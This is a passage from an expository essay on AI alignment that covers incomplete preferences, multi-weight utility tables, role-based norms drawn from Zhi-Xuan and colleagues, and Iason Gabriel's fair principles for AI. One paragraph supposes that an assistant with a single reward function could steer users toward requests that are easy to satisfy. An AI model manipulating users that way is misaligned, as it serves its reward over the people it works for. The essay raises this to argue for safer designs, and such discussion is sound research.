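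A designer can keep several utility functions and have the program rank one option above another only if every function does. For example, a person might think any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on freedom is reasonable, with the rest on security.

| Option | Freedom | Security | Score with 0.4 on freedom | Score with 0.6 on freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Move | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
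| Move for higher pay | 2 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 |

The program ranks moving for higher pay above moving for lower pay, because the first scores higher with both weights. It doesn't rank staying against either, which matches the person's judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention related methods that give an option a range of values or a separate reward for each objective. All of these can reveal hard choices that a single total would hide.

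The program still has to act when its functions rank the options differently, which was Hibbard's objection to agents without a complete ranking. An assistant can explain the options and leave the choice to the user, but a car with failed brakes can't wait for instructions. Its designers need a rule for choosing in such cases, and they should present that rule as their own decision, because it didn't come from the survey.

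Incomplete preferences can also lead a program, through a series of choices, to an option worse than the one it started with. If it ranks neither moving nor staying above the other at either level of pay, it might give up moving at the higher pay to stay, and then give up staying to move at the lower pay. Designers can prevent this by forbidding the program to accept anything worse than an option it has already given up.

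Incompleteness may even be useful. If one reward function covers everything an assistant does, the assistant can gain by steering the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have no preference between different kinds of task, and so have no reason to manipulate which kind they get. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

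Incomparability means that one number can't always represent what a person values. A single scale can still work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other. For harder choices, researchers should measure the range of weights that people find reasonable and let respondents say that they can't rank two options, much as *Indecision Modeling* let its participants say they were undecided.

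### Norms for a role instead of preferences

A more basic objection is that machines should not aim to satisfy preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, so preferences can be evidence about these but should not be the goal. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a preference captures only the end result of someone's reasoning. In the kidney interviews, for example, a record of choices would show that one participant began to count a patient's ability to work, but not the reason that made the change worth following.

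Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow norms suited to its role. Self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant should recognise that it may not know what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm other people. They argue that developers already train language models in roughly this way, although the developers describe it as learning human preferences. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally enjoy it.

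The difference affects both what to ask and whom to ask. In a hypothetical example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. A system that adds up these answers would write the stories. But the survey asked only about enjoyment, and copyright holders may have a good objection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. For judgements about harmful language, they suggest giving priority to the people it affects most, who also tend to know more about its effects.

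Under one proposal, the people with a stake in an AI system would negotiate its norms. The main reasons given are practical. People who could never agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes may still agree on a limited set of rules. Any developer who could realistically build an AI that serves humanity's combined preferences would have little incentive to do so, and such a system would concentrate enormous power. If negotiations fail, designers can ask what the parties would have agreed to, though the answer depends on the designers' judgement. Disagreement matters less when a system affects only its user.

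The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task is to find fair principles for AI, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into AI. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone. People reasonably hold different moral beliefs, so building the theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on those who disagree. Gabriel looks instead for principles that people can endorse for their own reasons. For example, one person may support human rights because they believe human life is sacred, and another because they believe rights protect people's welfare.

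Such principles could come from existing agreement, but that agreement can be shallow. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed on what those principles mean. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South and Central America had little representation. The public constitution for chatbots raised the same doubt about whether people agreed on what its principles meant.

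Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society or moral beliefs. He thinks these people would want AI to be safe and would probably want humans to keep some control over it. They might also insist that it benefit the worst-off. A third possibility is to combine individual views through voting and public debate. The aggregation theorems rule out a perfect voting method, but an actual vote can give principles a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument lacks.

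Surveys can contribute to all three approaches if they ask which rules people could accept as well as which outcomes they prefer. Suppose 100 people consider two rules for allocating a scarce treatment. Sixty prefer the first rule, but 35 of the others say they couldn't accept it. The other 40 prefer the second rule, and five people say they couldn't accept it. The first rule would win an ordinary preference survey. Designers looking for a rule that nearly everyone can accept would choose the second, then ask the five who object for their reasons.

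Those reasons matter because acceptance does not guarantee fairness. People who have always had very little may accept a bad rule because they have learned not to expect more. Others may reject a fair rule out of prejudice. Philosophers in this tradition therefore ask which rules people could reasonably reject. A survey can collect objections but can't establish which are reasonable. The wording of the question can also change the answers, as it did in the mine train experiment.

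Role-specific norms also fail to supply some of the numbers a reward function needs. The rules of the road may require a car to leave a cyclist enough room without specifying how much extra risk to its passengers is acceptable to give the cyclist another half metre. Researchers could ask some people to judge a manoeuvre as the cyclist, others to judge it as a passenger, and a third group to judge it without knowing which of the two they would be. Designers could then choose from the distances that all three groups accept.

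The case for norms is compatible with using empirical evidence, but it requires a larger change in what researchers measure than the other three objections do. A study would have to record the system's role, the rules people could accept in that role and the objections that remain. Preferences between outcomes would still help set the weights within those rules.
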